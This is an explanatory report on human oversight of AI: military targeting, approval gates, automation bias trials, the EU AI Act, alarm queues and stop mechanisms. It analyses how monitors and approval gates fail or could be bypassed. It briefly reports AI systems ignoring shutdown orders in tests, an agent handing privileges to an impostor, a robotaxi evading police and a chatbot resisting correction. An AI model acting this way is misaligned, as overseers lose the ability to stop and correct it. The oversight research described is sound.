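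The directive also applies only to weapons, so it does not directly govern software that just recommends targets. Maven could propose 1,000 targets in a day for ordinary guided missiles, and each missile would still count as a weapon under full human control. CSIS's proposal to treat the whole kill chain as a weapon system would close this gap. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 set an early September deadline for updating the directive. For cases such as Minab, it matters most whether any new text covers targeting software and whether it sets a minimum time or standard of evidence for approval.

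ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that by the time a system is in the field, its design has largely fixed the conditions for meaningful oversight. It therefore proposes that developers have their systems certified before the Pentagon awards a contract, so that the military and Congress know where a system is likely to fail. Certification would have addressed Patriot's overly broad missile criteria, but it would have been less useful in Minab if the cause was an old database entry, because such records change after a system is certified.

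### International talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. An expert group is trying to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, which need not be legally binding, and was due to report to a review conference in 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text.

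The group has recognised that having a human present is not enough. Its draft text of May 2025, which Kahn and colleagues quote, would have states take measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". A separate, non-binding political declaration on military AI, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and avoid this bias. Neither text specifies how much checking a target needs.

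States agree more easily on nuclear weapons. SIPRI (2026), a research institute in Stockholm, notes that China called for human control of "relevant weapon systems" at the UN in 2021. In 2024 China and the United States affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment would not have prevented the incident with the Chinese ship, where people made every decision after the false information had come in.

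### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Companies that supply AI have also tried to limit its military use. Anthropic asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk.

Courts have disagreed about the result. According to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a federal court in California found in August that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, with the majority accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to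 rehear the case in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The two sides disagree about whose input should count. A supplier's power to restrict its model is a safeguard that does not depend on a hurried officer, and the supplier may know better than the military where the model is unreliable. But the supplier does not answer to voters or to the chain of command, and a restriction that took effect during a battle could put soldiers in danger. Anthropic's proposed limit on autonomous weapons also would not have covered Maven's use in Iran if people approved each target.

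### Where speed justifies autonomy

The military case for autonomy is most convincing in defence against fast attacks. Suppose ten missiles appear 25 kilometres from a ship, each travelling at 300 metres a second. They will arrive in about 83 seconds, but an officer who needs ten seconds to approve each interception would need 100 seconds for all ten. As with a faulty trading program, intervention must come before the harm, and here human approval is too slow even if the officer makes no mistakes. ARI notes that Patriot, Aegis and the Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, can already select and engage targets without a human under defined conditions.

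Even some critics accept this exception. Summers describes automated air defence as working only within narrow limits that people set in advance. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, concedes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, where there are few objects to misidentify. The Tornado case, however, shows that conditions in the air are not always this simple.

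Ramos, a former US Army Ranger, argues that ground combat is different because soldiers have to infer what people intend. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding or planting a bomb. But his own experience also supports the case for autonomy. In Afghanistan in 2009, 20 hours into a firefight, he authorised his men to fire on a position that radio intercepts, snipers and a machine-gun team all indicated was the enemy's. It was the wrong position, and two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks AI might have helped by pointing out contradictions in the information, but that a person should still have made the decision. An advocate of autonomy could reply that if a machine would make fewer such mistakes, insisting on a human decision means more people die. Ramos's case therefore depends partly on whether machines can match human judgement in ground combat, and partly on the value of having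 someone who accepts responsibility, as he did immediately.

Summers adds that a lawful, accurate strike can still be unwise. In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether the forces could lawfully strike a target, and a policy adviser considers whether they should. A strike might divide an alliance or turn a neutral country hostile, and no fixed rule determines whether the military gain is worth that risk. If software reduces the time for a decision to seconds, the policy question is easier to drop than the legal one. Summers does not want militaries to give up AI, but he argues that they cannot keep their present form of oversight at machine speed and should agree now on which judgements must remain human. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned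 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions.

Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer, is the standard example of a person who refused to act on a computer's output. In 1983 he saw a computer warning of an American missile launch, correctly judged it false, and did not alert his superiors. He had some time, reason to doubt the warning, and the nerve to act on that doubt. A person who has to approve a target every minute or two, from a summary that doesn't show its sources, is in a much weaker position to refuse.

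The argument from speed also applies more to some targets than to others. If nobody responds quickly, a missile will hit the ship and a mobile rocket launcher may drive away, but a building stays where it is. Commanders may still want to hit many buildings at once, before the enemy can move people and equipment out of them or strike back, but that is a choice about the pace of a campaign. Unlike a Patriot crew with one minute left, they could have postponed the strike in Minab for a day to check the site against recent images.

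## Requiring human approval before the system acts

When an action can wait, an organisation can require a person to approve it first. The system then cannot act before someone has had a chance to review the action, unless it can bypass the approval step. But the reviewer may still approve a mistake, as most of the testers did when Claude Code showed them a dangerous command. How useful approval is therefore depends on which requests reach the reviewer and whether the reviewer still judges each one.

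### How an approval gate works

An approval gate holds an action until a person has decided on it. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) proposes one for AI agents. An organisation sets the conditions that trigger an approval request, such as a large payment, low confidence from the agent or a legal requirement. The gate then finds the person in the relevant role, such as a particular manager, and contacts them through a channel that suits the urgency.

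The approval request describes the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and any limits that apply. The reviewer can approve the action, reject it or postpone the decision. The gate can collect the facts from the organisation's records instead of from the agent. This is safer because an agent that has misread a patient's weight would otherwise pass the wrong figure to the reviewer.

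Reviewers can also have more than a yes-or-no choice. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) describe a method in which the system produces a set of answers that includes the right one with at least a chosen probability. If the set contains a single answer, the system uses it. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. On some tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they could choose only from the set.

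Cheng and Cheng's gate records whether a person or an automatic rule made each decision. A fuller record would also include what the reviewer saw, how long they spent on it and how the action turned out. A hospital or bank can't count its mistakes unless it records the outcomes.

A gate also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers. In Cheng and Cheng's design, the agent keeps checking for a decision or waits for a notification, with no deadline or fallback. A delay may be harmless for an invoice, but a patient could run out of a drug before anyone responds. The gate could pass the request to a second reviewer after a set time, or cancel it and alert whoever needed the action. If it lets the action go ahead after a deadline, the human is no longer in the loop, because a reviewer who is too busy to answer has the same effect as one who approves.

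Cheng and Cheng keep the approval gate separate from the agents, so that an organisation can apply the same approval rules to all of them. However, the gate relies on the agent to call it when a decision needs approval, so an agent that failed to call it or ignored the answer could still act. The protection is stronger if the pharmacy or payment system rejects any instruction without a valid approval.

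They also suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that the agent can safely take them alone. But careless reviewers also approve repeatedly, so an organisation should first have someone independently check a sample of the approved actions.

### Choosing which actions need approval

Requiring approval for every action would cancel most of the labour saving and exhaust the reviewers. One alternative is to sort actions by how much harm a mistake could do and how easily someone could undo it. The table does this for a hypothetical hospital agent that takes 2,000 actions in a ten-hour day.

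| Type of action | Example | Actions per day | Rule | Minutes per review | Review time per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor harm, easy to undo | Filing a letter in a patient's record | 1,400 | Agent acts; staff check 1% | 1 | 14 minutes |
| Minor harm, hard to undo | Texting an appointment reminder | 400 | Agent acts; staff check 5% | 1 | 20 minutes |
| Serious harm, easy to undo | Moving an urgent appointment | 140 | Approval first | 2 | 280 minutes |
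| Serious harm, hard to undo | Sending a prescription to a pharmacy | 60 | Approval first | 5 | 300 minutes |

Staff between them spend about ten hours a day on review, compared with nearly 40 if they had to approve every action. Moving an urgent appointment needs approval because, although a clerk could move it back in seconds, the patient might miss treatment before anyone notices the change. If staff could reliably check every moved appointment within the hour, the hospital could let the agent move appointments without prior approval.

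The 200 approvals take 580 minutes, which over ten hours would give a single reviewer 58 minutes of work every hour. One person could in theory do this, but would need five hours to catch up after a ten-minute interruption. The hospital therefore needs a second reviewer or fewer requests.

Sorting requests by potential harm does not make errors more common among them. If 1% of the agent's actions are wrong in every category, reviewers will see two errors in 200 requests a day, which is still a pattern that produces approval fatigue. To raise the share of errors among the requests reviewed, the gate needs a signal that predicts them, such as the agent's uncertainty, as in learning to defer. Suppose such a signal picks out 50 of the 200 requests, and these contain 80% of the errors. About one reviewed request in 31 would then be wrong instead of one in 100, but a potentially serious error would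 go through unreviewed every two or three days.

### What a reviewer needs

Even a manageable number of requests does little good if the reviewer cannot judge or change them. Sterz and colleagues argue that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and that a person can do this effectively only under four conditions:

- **Causal power:** the person can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
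- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing and what an intervention would change.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose any available course of action and carry it out, which may be impossible for someone who is exhausted or too bored to concentrate.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests.

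A doctor who reviews the hospital agent's prescriptions lacks causal power if the pharmacy dispenses the drugs even when the doctor rejects them, and lacks epistemic access if the approval request leaves out the patient's other medicines. All four conditions are matters of degree, and Sterz and colleagues deliberately do not specify how much of each is enough, because this varies with the setting. Their list is therefore more useful for identifying what a reviewer lacks than for proving that an arrangement is safe.

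An organisation can unintentionally make a reviewer less willing to correct a system. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who must hire the best candidates and also correct unfairness in the software that ranks them. These duties conflict if the manager can correct the unfairness only by interviewing candidates who seem weaker. Sterz and colleagues also warn that people may avoid overriding a system if they have to file a report each time. A hospital could reduce that pressure by asking reviewers to explain a random sample of approvals as well as refusals.

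How the job is designed also affects reviewers' motivation. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research into job design, recommends giving reviewers stimulating tasks, autonomy and a sense that their contribution matters. This could make reviewers more likely to have good intentions, but it would not stop someone with a conflicting interest.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

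The most developed argument against relying on human reviewers is that they can make a bad system look acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 policies from around the world. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require a person to keep discretion over the decision, and the strictest call for "meaningful" human oversight.

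Green argues first that people generally cannot do what these policies expect. London police judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, and several studies found that they treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Explaining an algorithm's advice can increase people's trust in it even when the advice is wrong.

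Green also argues that if oversight does not work, requiring it gives governments false confidence in systems they should improve or reject. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider risk scores from a program called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that is never allowed to change one is useless.

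Oversight rules can also shift blame from the people who chose a system to those who operate it. After Detroit police wrongly arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, the technology companies and the police chief blamed the investigators. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. An investigator who rejected 90% of that system's false matches and accepted every true one would confirm about ten false matches and four true ones out of every 100, so about 70% of the confirmed matches would still be wrong. Even a careful reviewer could not have made such a system reliable. Chiodo and colleagues use Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame and so protects a faulty system.

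Green adds that some uses of an algorithm, such as mass surveillance, may be unjust even if human reviewers corrected every error, and that good oversight would make these uses harder to oppose.

Sterz and colleagues reply that it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight before defining what makes it effective. They call the evidence mixed and cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors. Green himself acknowledges one of these cases, an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistakes.

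On their account, a reviewer is also morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so an organisation that withholds any of these cannot fairly shift blame to the reviewer. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports an experiment on the oversight of a drone that crashed. Participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, than participants who had one. The experiment measured how overseers see their own role, and an employer or a court may still blame them.

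The disagreement is partly about the burden of proof. Green does not want algorithms to run unsupervised, and proposes that agencies justify both the algorithm and the human oversight before using them. An agency would publish evidence that people can oversee the algorithm and that it improves their decisions, and the public would have to approve its use. The Swedish breast screening trial produced this kind of evidence, because it tested the AI and the radiologists together. But gathering such evidence takes time, and meanwhile people make decisions without an algorithm that might have helped them.

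### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The best-known legal requirement for human oversight of AI is in the EU's AI Act. *Article 14* requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can effectively oversee them in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The Act covers many uses in medicine and lending but exempts systems used only for military purposes.

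The people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to halt the system with a stop button or a similar control. These duties apply as far as they are appropriate and proportionate. A system with a human on the loop could also comply, because the duties do not generally require a person to approve each action in advance.

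Article 14 requires developers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. This is a modest requirement, since Qazi and colleagues found that wrong advice misled physicians even after 20 hours of AI training. Sterz and colleagues question why the law singles out one bias when fatigue, low motivation and other biases matter too. They add that the law does not cover understanding the system's input and has little that directly matches their condition that overseers have fitting intentions.

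The rule for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, comes closest to an approval gate. Under *Article 14*, nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. National or EU law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. According to the Act's explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator.

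The protection a second person adds depends on how independent their judgement is. If each person wrongly confirms 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people's judgements, and at that level both would confirm about 11%. The figure could be higher still if the second person knew the first person's answer.

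None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for many systems on 2 August 2026, but National Law Review reports that an amending regulation delaying them entered into force on 27 July. The new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those that assess creditworthiness, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the delay covers the part of the Act that contains Article 14.

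One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. A developer that follows the EU's official standards can presume it complies with the matching legal requirements. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that it is still hard to define effective oversight or to test whether a person understands a system well enough. Until standards or courts settle this, a company could give its reviewers every power on the list without knowing whether they catch errors.

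### Making reviewers think before they see the answer

Researchers have tested several ways to help people catch an AI's mistakes. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) studied cognitive forcing, designing a system so that people have to think about a decision before accepting its advice. Their 199 online participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in pictures of meals and chose a replacement. A simulated AI advised them and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

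The researchers tried three forms of forcing. Some participants made their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button. A comparison group saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. The table gives the results for identifying the ingredient to remove.

| Result | No AI | AI with immediate explanation | AI with forcing |
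|---|---|---|---|
| Correct on all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | n/a | 64% | 48% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers, though people without AI still did much better on those questions. Forcing barely changed overall accuracy. Based on the averages, when the AI was right, people were correct about 67% of the time with forcing and 72% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, forcing would lower overall accuracy with any AI that is wrong less than about one time in five. It could still be worthwhile if accepting wrong advice does much more harm than rejecting good advice.

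The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not show that recording one's own decision works better than a short wait. Participants found the forcing designs more complex, and those who liked or trusted the system less tended to do better when it was wrong. A design that improves scrutiny may therefore be unpopular. It also takes time, since a 30-second wait before each of the hospital's 200 approvals would add 100 minutes a day.

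### An AI that critiques the doctor's reasoning

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) also tested the order in which people and AI give their opinions. Seventy American doctors diagnosed written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. The AI compared its analysis with the doctor's, pointed out where they disagreed and critiqued each possible diagnosis. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other gave theirs first.

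Doctors scored an average of 85% when the AI went first and 82% when they went first, a difference that could be due to chance. They scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps when the AI went first. With ordinary reference materials alone, doctors scored 75%. That baseline appears to consist of the answers that doctors who went first gave before they saw the AI, since it covers the same number of cases as that group. Some of their improvement could have come from taking a second look.

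These results seem to be weak evidence against having doctors record their own judgement first. The AI alone averaged 87%, and when an AI is more accurate than the doctors, its influence usually helps them. An independent first judgement is meant to protect against the AI's mistakes, and the trial did not plant any. After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors who had answered first improved their diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and did worse in 12.

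The doctors also influenced the AI. Everett and colleagues compared a sample of cases from the two groups and found that the AI's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses in 48% of cases when the doctor went first, but in only 3% when the AI went first. If the AI sees the doctor's answer first, their agreement may partly reflect that influence. A system could avoid this by completing its analysis before receiving the doctor's answer.

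At least 95% of the doctors in each group said they would use this system in their daily work. Among those who followed the instructions, doctors who answered before the AI took about 12 minutes a case, compared with 10.5 minutes when the AI answered first.

### A warning light for doubtful advice

In 2026, Qazi and colleagues tested a quicker measure, a nudge that flags possibly wrong advice. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked through six cases and could consult ChatGPT-5.1, whose recommendations for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

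This is direct evidence that a design change can help doctors when some of the advice is wrong. The gain is about half the 14-point loss in the team's earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and are not directly comparable. The doctors received the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so the result does not show which one helped.

The researchers based the traffic light on the average rating from three other language models, so it was itself a form of AI advice. Those models may spot a deliberately planted error more easily than a mistake they would also have made. If so, the nudge could be less effective in practice than in the trial, and a green light on a shared mistake could make doctors more confident in the wrong answer.

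Doctors can read a coloured light in a moment, so the nudge probably delays them less than a forced wait. The main extra requirement is running three more models for every recommendation. Doctors might also stop noticing the light after months of use, which a trial with six cases cannot test.

### Planted errors and other proposals

Mitchell and colleagues list many other measures to support people who oversee AI agents. They draw on research from several fields but did not test the measures. The table gives some of their proposals and the likely drawback of each.

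| Proposal | How it works | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning prompts | Before an important approval, the reviewer answers a question such as what evidence would change their mind | Extra time, and stock answers once the question becomes familiar |
| Batch review | The agent finishes a unit of work and shows all its changes together | Early mistakes affect later steps before anyone sees them |
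| Automatic pre-checks | Software checks anything that does not need human judgement | Someone has to build and maintain the checks |
| Monitoring of reviewers | Software looks for falling review times or fewer disagreements | Surveillance of staff, who may learn to satisfy the measure |
| Breaks, shifts and rotation | Reviewers rest, share long tasks or switch to other work | More trained staff and more handovers |
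| Separate roles | The reviewer does not benefit from approving the action | Another person who understands the work |

Better explanations may not make most of this unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but argue that no interface can fully solve the fatigue of a long session. Buçinca's results also count against relying on explanations. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw an explanation immediately were right only 8% of the time.

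Planting errors is a more direct way to check whether reviewers are paying attention. Airport security software already adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags and tells screeners whether they spotted them. An organisation could similarly mix requests that should be rejected into an agent's real ones, and give reviewers a break or more training if they miss too many. The test Anthropic commissioned, which used dangerous commands, did not examine whether planting errors regularly makes people more careful.

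Signal detection theory gives a reason to expect that planting errors would help reviewers catch real ones. The reviewer in the earlier example has a sensitivity of 2.5, and missing an error is ten times as bad as a false alarm. When one output in 1,000 is wrong, a reviewer using the best threshold catches only a little over a quarter of errors. If the organisation plants nine more errors per 1,000 outputs and the reviewer responds as though all of them were real, the share caught rises to nearly two-thirds. False alarms also rise, from about one per 1,000 correct outputs to 15. The benefit would disappear if reviewers learned to recognise the planted errors.

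Planting errors also takes care and patience. The gate must block a planted action even if the reviewer approves it, and staff may resent feeling that their employer is trying to trick them. At nine planted errors per 1,000 requests, the hospital's reviewers would together see about two a day. Collecting 100 results would take about 11 weeks, which is enough to measure a catch rate of around 80% to within about eight percentage points.

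Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI, to keep the skills they need to judge its work. The Polish and Norwegian colonoscopy studies measured whether skills declined, but neither tested whether regular practice without AI prevents a decline.

Practising without AI can harm patients as well as burden staff. If a hospital with results like those in Repici and colleagues' colonoscopy trial did one examination in ten without AI, doctors would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients per 1,000. Tasks that allow a second look avoid this problem. A radiologist can read a scan alone and then check the AI's marks. This takes longer, but it provides practice on every case while keeping the AI's help.

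## Supervising a running system and stopping it

An organisation that lets a system act without approval can still keep a person on the loop to correct it. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), by Baum and Laux, distinguishes three ways of doing this: live supervision, review afterwards, and limits set beforehand.

A hospital could use all three with an agent that orders medicines by capping the doses it may order, having a pharmacist respond to alarms while it works, and reviewing a sample of orders every week. Only live supervision can interrupt a mistake that nobody foresaw, but it also demands the most of people. Mitchell and colleagues note that watching in real time can reveal mistakes early but is often more than users can keep up with. People who review the work afterwards can go at their own pace and choose what to check.

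### Three months of reviewing an AI tutor

Researchers know little about how people do this work day to day. According to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), most studies either use artificial checking tasks under controlled conditions or discuss oversight only in theory. One exception is *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026), a field study of review after the fact that followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months.

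Besides teaching, the tutors read anonymised conversations between an AI learning assistant and the course's 159 students, and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. They had to review at least five conversations a week and could skip most of the 2,493 interactions. They found the workload manageable, though one called the work "time-consuming for the wrong reasons". The work was repetitive, and they doubted that it made any difference.

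The tutors' doubt was reasonable, because they could notice and report errors but rarely saw the system change. The lecturer wanted to assess the quality of the feedback before letting it affect students, and so changed the assistant's instructions only once.

In the ninth week, the researchers changed the interface. The tutors liked a filter for choosing which conversations to review and a page for sharing examples with each other. These features made the work more varied and less isolated, but the tutors still could not tell whether their feedback mattered. They also gave contradictory feedback, because nobody had decided exactly how the assistant should behave. Faas and colleagues conclude that someone in charge has to set that standard before an interface can display it.

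The study covered eight tutors and only about three weeks of the new interface, so it cannot establish how common these problems are. It also did not measure whether the tutors caught more errors. But it points to an inexpensive step employers can take, which is to tell reviewers what resulted from their corrections.

### What raises an alarm

Live supervision of more than a few agents depends on alarms, because nobody can read everything the agents do. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) requires a review for some actions every time, and lets the software that coordinates the agents trigger one when costs mount up or behaviour looks unusual. The software's triggers are useful when an agent drifts away from its task through steps that each look reasonable. Perez cites a 2026 study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of such violations, on average nearly four steps in advance.

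A person still has to interpret the alarm correctly. In 2014, high-pressure alarms went off at DuPont's chemical plant in La Porte, Texas. Staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed water, but the cause was methyl mercaptan, a toxic chemical whose release killed four workers. People can easily explain away an alarm that has usually had a harmless cause.

AI models can do some of the supervising. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested five as supervisors of other AI agents and scored them on the damage they prevented, with a deduction for their interruptions. The best two had net scores of 29.1 and 27.5 points. Together, the five raised false alarms in 21 of 149 checks (14%) on runs that went on to succeed. At that rate, staff at a company with 200 successful runs a day would have to deal with about 28 false alarms daily.

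### How many agents one person can supervise

*Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) describes oversight on this scale as a problem of rationing attention. Besanson (2026), in *SARC*, treats it as a queue. Suppose that *k* alarms arrive every hour and a single supervisor can deal with *m* an hour. If alarms arrive at random and some take longer than others, the average wait before the supervisor opens one is

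*W* = *k* / [*m*(*m* − *k*)]

The table assumes that each agent raises an alarm every two hours on average and that an alarm takes four minutes to deal with, so *m* is 15.

| Agents | Alarms per hour | Supervisor's time in use | Average wait | Alarms unopened after ten minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 33% | 2 minutes | 6% |
| 20 | 10 | 67% | 8 minutes | 29% |
| 24 | 12 | 80% | 16 minutes | 49% |
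| 27 | 13.5 | 90% | 36 minutes | 70% |
| 30 | 15 | 100% | Keeps growing | Nearly all, eventually |

As the number of agents grows, the wait for the supervisor to answer an alarm rises slowly at first and then steeply. With 40 agents, 20 alarms arrive every hour and the supervisor can answer only 15, so the backlog grows by five each hour.

Besanson compares the average time an alarm waits with the time in which someone can still undo the action. An organisation should also check its slowest responses. With 20 agents, the average wait is eight minutes, but 29% of the alarms would wait longer than ten minutes, which is too late if the action can only be undone within ten minutes.

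Real queues may be worse, because alarms often have a common cause. If a failed data feed sets off alarms from 20 agents at once, the supervisor will not reach the last one for 76 minutes. The formula also does not account for fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that referring more cases to a tiring reviewer can make oversight less safe. Suppose a monitor passes on the 100 most suspicious of 1,000 actions, including eight of the ten dangerous ones, and the reviewer stops 90% of those eight, or about seven. If the monitor instead passes on all 1,000 and the reviewer's catch rate falls to 50%, the reviewer stops only five.

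*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for agents outpacing the people who check them, and warns that it can go unnoticed for a long time before anything visibly fails. Recording how long alarms go unanswered would reveal part of the problem earlier than counting accidents.

Organisations can shorten the wait for a supervisor by reducing the number of alarms, hiring more supervisors or sharing the work better. When two supervisors each watch 20 agents, alarms wait an average of eight minutes. If both supervisors take alarms from a shared queue for all 40 agents, the average falls to about three minutes, because neither sits idle while alarms wait for the other.

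Alarms, like approval requests, need a rule for when nobody answers in time. In Besanson's example, the system holds purchase orders of €50,000 or more and refuses them if no manager decides within ten minutes. The equivalent for an agent already at work is to pause it, if pausing is safe.

### Four questions about any stop

Perez, a law professor, argues that to stop a system effectively, an organisation needs a stop button and must also decide who may use it, on what evidence, and whose knowledge counts. The table compares the answers for two older technologies with those for AI agents.

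| Question | Escalator | Chemical plant | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can people stop? | The whole machine, at once and usually safely | The process, in a planned order | One part, while others may keep running |
| Who may stop it? | Anyone present | Trained operators, regulators and courts | Several companies, each for its own part |
| On what evidence? | A visible danger | Readings beyond set limits | Mostly the company's own judgement |
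| Whose knowledge counts? | Anyone's | That of qualified staff and officials | Split among developer, deployer and user |

Even a safeguard as simple as the escalator's stop button can fail if nobody presses it. In February 2026 a man became trapped at the bottom of an escalator in Somerville, Massachusetts. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders about the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another person in July, someone stopped it within about two minutes. Two cases prove little, but they are consistent with the view that people need to know they are allowed to intervene.

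Giving everyone the power to stop a system invites misuse. One British train operator recorded 219 malicious uses of its emergency alarms in 2018. California's oil refinery rules take a middle course. Any employee may recommend a shutdown, and the qualified operator in charge may order it.

The person giving orders to an AI agent may also be an impostor. Perez cites a case in which an agent deleted its own files and gave its administrative privileges to a stranger who had copied the owner's display name. Because models have also ignored genuine orders in shutdown tests, Perez wants the stop to rely on controls that an agent cannot alter or disable.

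### Halting safely and starting again

A stopped system can still be dangerous. In July 2013, a train loaded with crude oil was parked on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec, when its locomotive caught fire. Firefighters followed railway instructions and shut off the engine, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The air pressure leaked away, and the driver had set too few hand brakes to hold the train. It rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

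An AI agent can also leave tasks unfinished when it is stopped. Perez identifies six places to halt one: the model, its connections to other services, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors and the power supply. Different companies may control them, and none is sufficient alone. If the developer stops the model from answering, instructions it has already issued may still be carried out. If a hospital cuts off one tool, the program may try another.

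For the hospital's medicine-ordering agent, a safe halt would therefore mean blocking new orders, cancelling pending ones and telling staff which patients still need attention. Perez also proposes a delay before some actions become irreversible, such as holding a bank transfer before it settles, with exceptions where waiting would be dangerous. Hospitals, banks and utilities would also need to be able to provide a minimum service without the AI, which requires staff who can still do the work.

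A system that has been stopped also needs conditions for restarting. Aviation regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second fatal crash. The US regulator lifted its ban 20 months later but required specified corrections to each aircraft before it could fly again. AI has no comparable legal procedure. In June 2026 a US government order barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company withdrew both models from everyone because it could not sort users by nationality. It restored worldwide access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after training a filter to block a method of bypassing the model's safeguards, but no statute specified what evidence was needed to restore access.

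### What happened in 1,213 incidents

In a study revised in October 2026, Perez also examined how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classified 1,400 incidents. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

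In 972 of these cases, or about 80%, no person or technical control stopped the system. Among the 241 stops, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered a halt in 58, courts ordered one in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off access in 34. A built-in technical cutoff stopped the system in only 32, or 13%.

Perez calls a system agentic if it pursues a goal over several steps and acts on the world with limited supervision. The definition includes self-driving cars and patrol robots as well as software agents. Assistive systems help a person make a decision. The next table combines Perez's figures on autonomy and on what could have stopped each system.

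| Outcome | Non-agentic | Assistive | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 155 (18%) | 48 (23%) | 38 (32%) |
| A stop was available but nobody used it | 190 | 103 | 47 |
| Nobody had the legal authority to require a stop | 467 | 34 | 5 |
| The technical means to stop it did not exist | 71 | 25 | 30 |
| Total | 883 | 210 | 120 |

Agentic systems had the highest stop rate (first row), which counts against the simple claim that autonomy prevents correction. For the same type of harm, their odds of being stopped were about three times those of non-agentic systems. Perez found only two cases in which a system resisted. In 2022 a Cruise robotaxi drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over, and in 2025 the chatbot Grok kept inserting a political theme into unrelated answers despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

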